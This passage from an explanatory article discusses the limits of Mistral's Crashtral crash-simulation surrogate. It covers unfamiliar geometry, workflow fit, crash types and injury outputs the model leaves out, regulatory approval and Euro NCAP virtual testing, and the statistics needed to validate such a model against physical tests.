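**The model fails on unfamiliar designs.** O’Shei notes that engineering surrogates often break down on geometry outside their training set. Without fine-tuning, Crashtral misplaced the nodes of an unfamiliar pickup by 106 mm on average. Mistral's answer is to fine-tune the model and run a solver on every finalist. The solver runs catch bad designs that Crashtral rated highly, but miss good designs that it rated badly, because those never reach the solver. Engineers could estimate how often Crashtral rejects good designs by also running the solver on ten randomly chosen rejects.

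**It may not fit the way engineers work.** Some commenters thought that the people behind such models understand too little about how companies develop hardware. A November 2026 paper on a smaller surrogate, *From AI Surrogate to Engineering Tool* (2026), gives a good idea of what fitting in involves. That surrogate predicts which way the fibres lie in a reinforced plastic part, which determines how stiff the part is in each direction. Its intended users are crash engineers who have a drawing of the part and a proposed layout of the points where plastic enters the mould. For routine use, it has to meet these criteria:

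- A prediction takes no more than 5 minutes.
- The fibre direction is within 45 degrees of the reference wherever it affects the material's response.
- When the predicted fibres go into the crash model, the peak load is within 20 percent of a physical test of the component.
- The output goes into the crash model's material data without manual repair.

The surrogate must also add no time to the schedule for building the full-vehicle model.

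Crashtral would meet the time limit, because it takes about three minutes to predict a whole crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes. It also starts from the mesh that crash engineers already build and predicts values for the same nodes and elements as the solver, so they should be able to inspect the results with familiar software. But the need for a mesh is a limitation. Engineers can change a thickness in seconds, but to change the shape of a rail they have to remesh it and reconnect its welds. Early in a project, when there is only a sketch of the body, there may be no mesh. Mistral would have to speed up this preparation too for engineers to explore thousands of shapes as well as thousands of thicknesses.

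Commenters also asked for a comparison with BeamNG, a driving game in which cars deform in real time. The comparison would be entertaining but a poor test of engineering accuracy. The game represents a car as points joined by springy beams, with far fewer points than a crash mesh, and its developers tune it to run fast and look right.

### Which crashes and injuries it leaves out

The preview version predicts one kind of crash, a full-width frontal impact into a rigid wall. Faisal reports that Mistral plans to add side and rear impacts in later versions, and that the model is not yet a production tool. He mentions no plan for offset frontal crashes, although these are at least as important for a carmaker. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's frontal tests, 40 or 25 percent of the car's width hits the barrier at 64 km/h. A rail design that does well against a full-width wall can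 fail when the barrier misses the rail, as it can in the 25 percent test. Until Mistral adds the other crash types, engineers will have to run the solver on every promising design for each type, and the design that did best in Crashtral's screening may do worse than others in those crashes.

Several commenters hoped to use the model for pedestrian safety. In the usual tests, a laboratory fires a dummy head at the bonnet and measures how abruptly it stops. This would be a good task for a surrogate, since each car is tested at many points and each impact involves only a small part of the structure. But Crashtral's training data includes no head impacts of this kind, so Mistral would need new simulations and an input for where the head strikes.

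Crashtral also predicts only the structure. The outputs that Razzaq lists are displacement, stress and plastic strain, which leaves several other things an engineer needs to know:

| Question | What Crashtral gives the engineer |
|---|---|
| How badly is the occupant hurt? | No dummy injuries, only estimates from the car's motion |
| Do the belt and airbag work in time? | Nothing on either |
| Does a sheet or weld tear? | High strain as a warning, but no prediction of the tear |
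| Does the battery catch fire? | Deformation around the battery, but nothing on damaged cells or heat |

Engineers can fill the first two gaps with a second simulation, which applies the cabin's motion from a structural run to a model of the seat, belt, airbag and dummy. It computes only what happens inside the cabin, so it is much quicker than simulating the whole car. Crashtral could supply the motion, but errors in its deceleration would carry over into the dummy's results. Those errors were almost 6 percent for the 5-millisecond peak even on a familiar truck. An airbag that inflates a few milliseconds late can greatly change the injury figures, so before relying on the results, engineers would have to check how sensitive they are to such errors.

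Tearing is harder to add to a prediction afterwards, because when a weld fails, its load moves to the welds next to it, which can change the rest of the crash. An engineer who sees dangerously high strain in Crashtral's prediction knows that something may tear, but everything the model predicts after that moment is suspect.

### Approval and ratings

A carmaker needs more than a good crash prediction before it can sell a car. In the United States, the carmaker itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA buys cars and crashes them to check. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, usually after physical tests with an independent technical service. Rating programmes such as Euro NCAP also test cars to inform buyers.

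For official approval, EU law lets carmakers replace the physical test with a simulation for certain listed requirements, if they first show that the two give comparable results. Gosselin (2026) reports in *Techno décryptée : BMW et l'IA dans les tests d’impact* that BMW became the first carmaker in Germany to officially replace some physical impact tests with simulations. BMW calls the combination of physical and virtual tests "hybrid homologation" (homologation is the industry's word for official approval). This approach is separate from BMW's AI project with Mistral.

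Euro NCAP began using simulations in its ratings in 2024, for occupants on the side of the car away from the impact, and its 2026 rules extend virtual testing to frontal crashes. The carmaker runs the simulations and submits the results. Some simulations repeat a physical test, so Euro NCAP can compare the two before it accepts simulations of untested situations. Euro NCAP can then rate a car for more body sizes and kinds of impact without destroying a car for each.

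Faisal reports that Crashtral cannot replace conventional simulation or the physical tests used for safety certification.

### What would make a surrogate count

A surrogate would first have to match physical tests. So far, Mistral has compared Crashtral only with the solver. Engineers often compare a simulated curve, such as the cabin's deceleration, with the measured one using the score in the technical specification ISO/TS 18571:

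$$R = 0.4\,Z + 0.2\,E_P + 0.2\,E_M + 0.2\,E_S$$

*Z* measures how well the simulated curve stays within a band around the measured one. The other three terms measure agreement in timing, size and slope. All four run from 0 to 1. If a surrogate scored 0.9 for the band, 1 for timing, 0.9 for size and 0.4 for slope, its total would be 0.82. Small wobbles in Crashtral's predicted positions would mostly lower the slope score, so the total could be fairly high even if the deceleration curve is too rough for an airbag engineer to use.

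An approval authority would also care about the worst predictions, and the published averages say little about those. Suppose a surrogate stays within an agreed error limit in all of *n* test crashes. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

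If the surrogate had no failures in 128 crashes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. With no failures in 873 crashes, the rate could still be 0.3 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a carmaker would need about 3,000 crashes without a failure. It can simulate that many with a solver, but 3,000 physical tests at $30,000 each would cost $90 million. It would therefore have to compare the surrogate with the solver in thousands of cases and the solver with real cars in a few, then add the two errors.

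Such a record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested and to designs like those in the test. Every round of fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the carmaker would have to stop fine-tuning or repeat the tests after each round. It would also need a rule for recognising when a new car falls outside the tested range.

A surrogate would help a carmaker little in getting a finished design approved, because approval takes only a few crashes and the solver can compute each one overnight. It could become useful if ratings programmes started to ask for thousands of combinations of speed, angle and occupant size.
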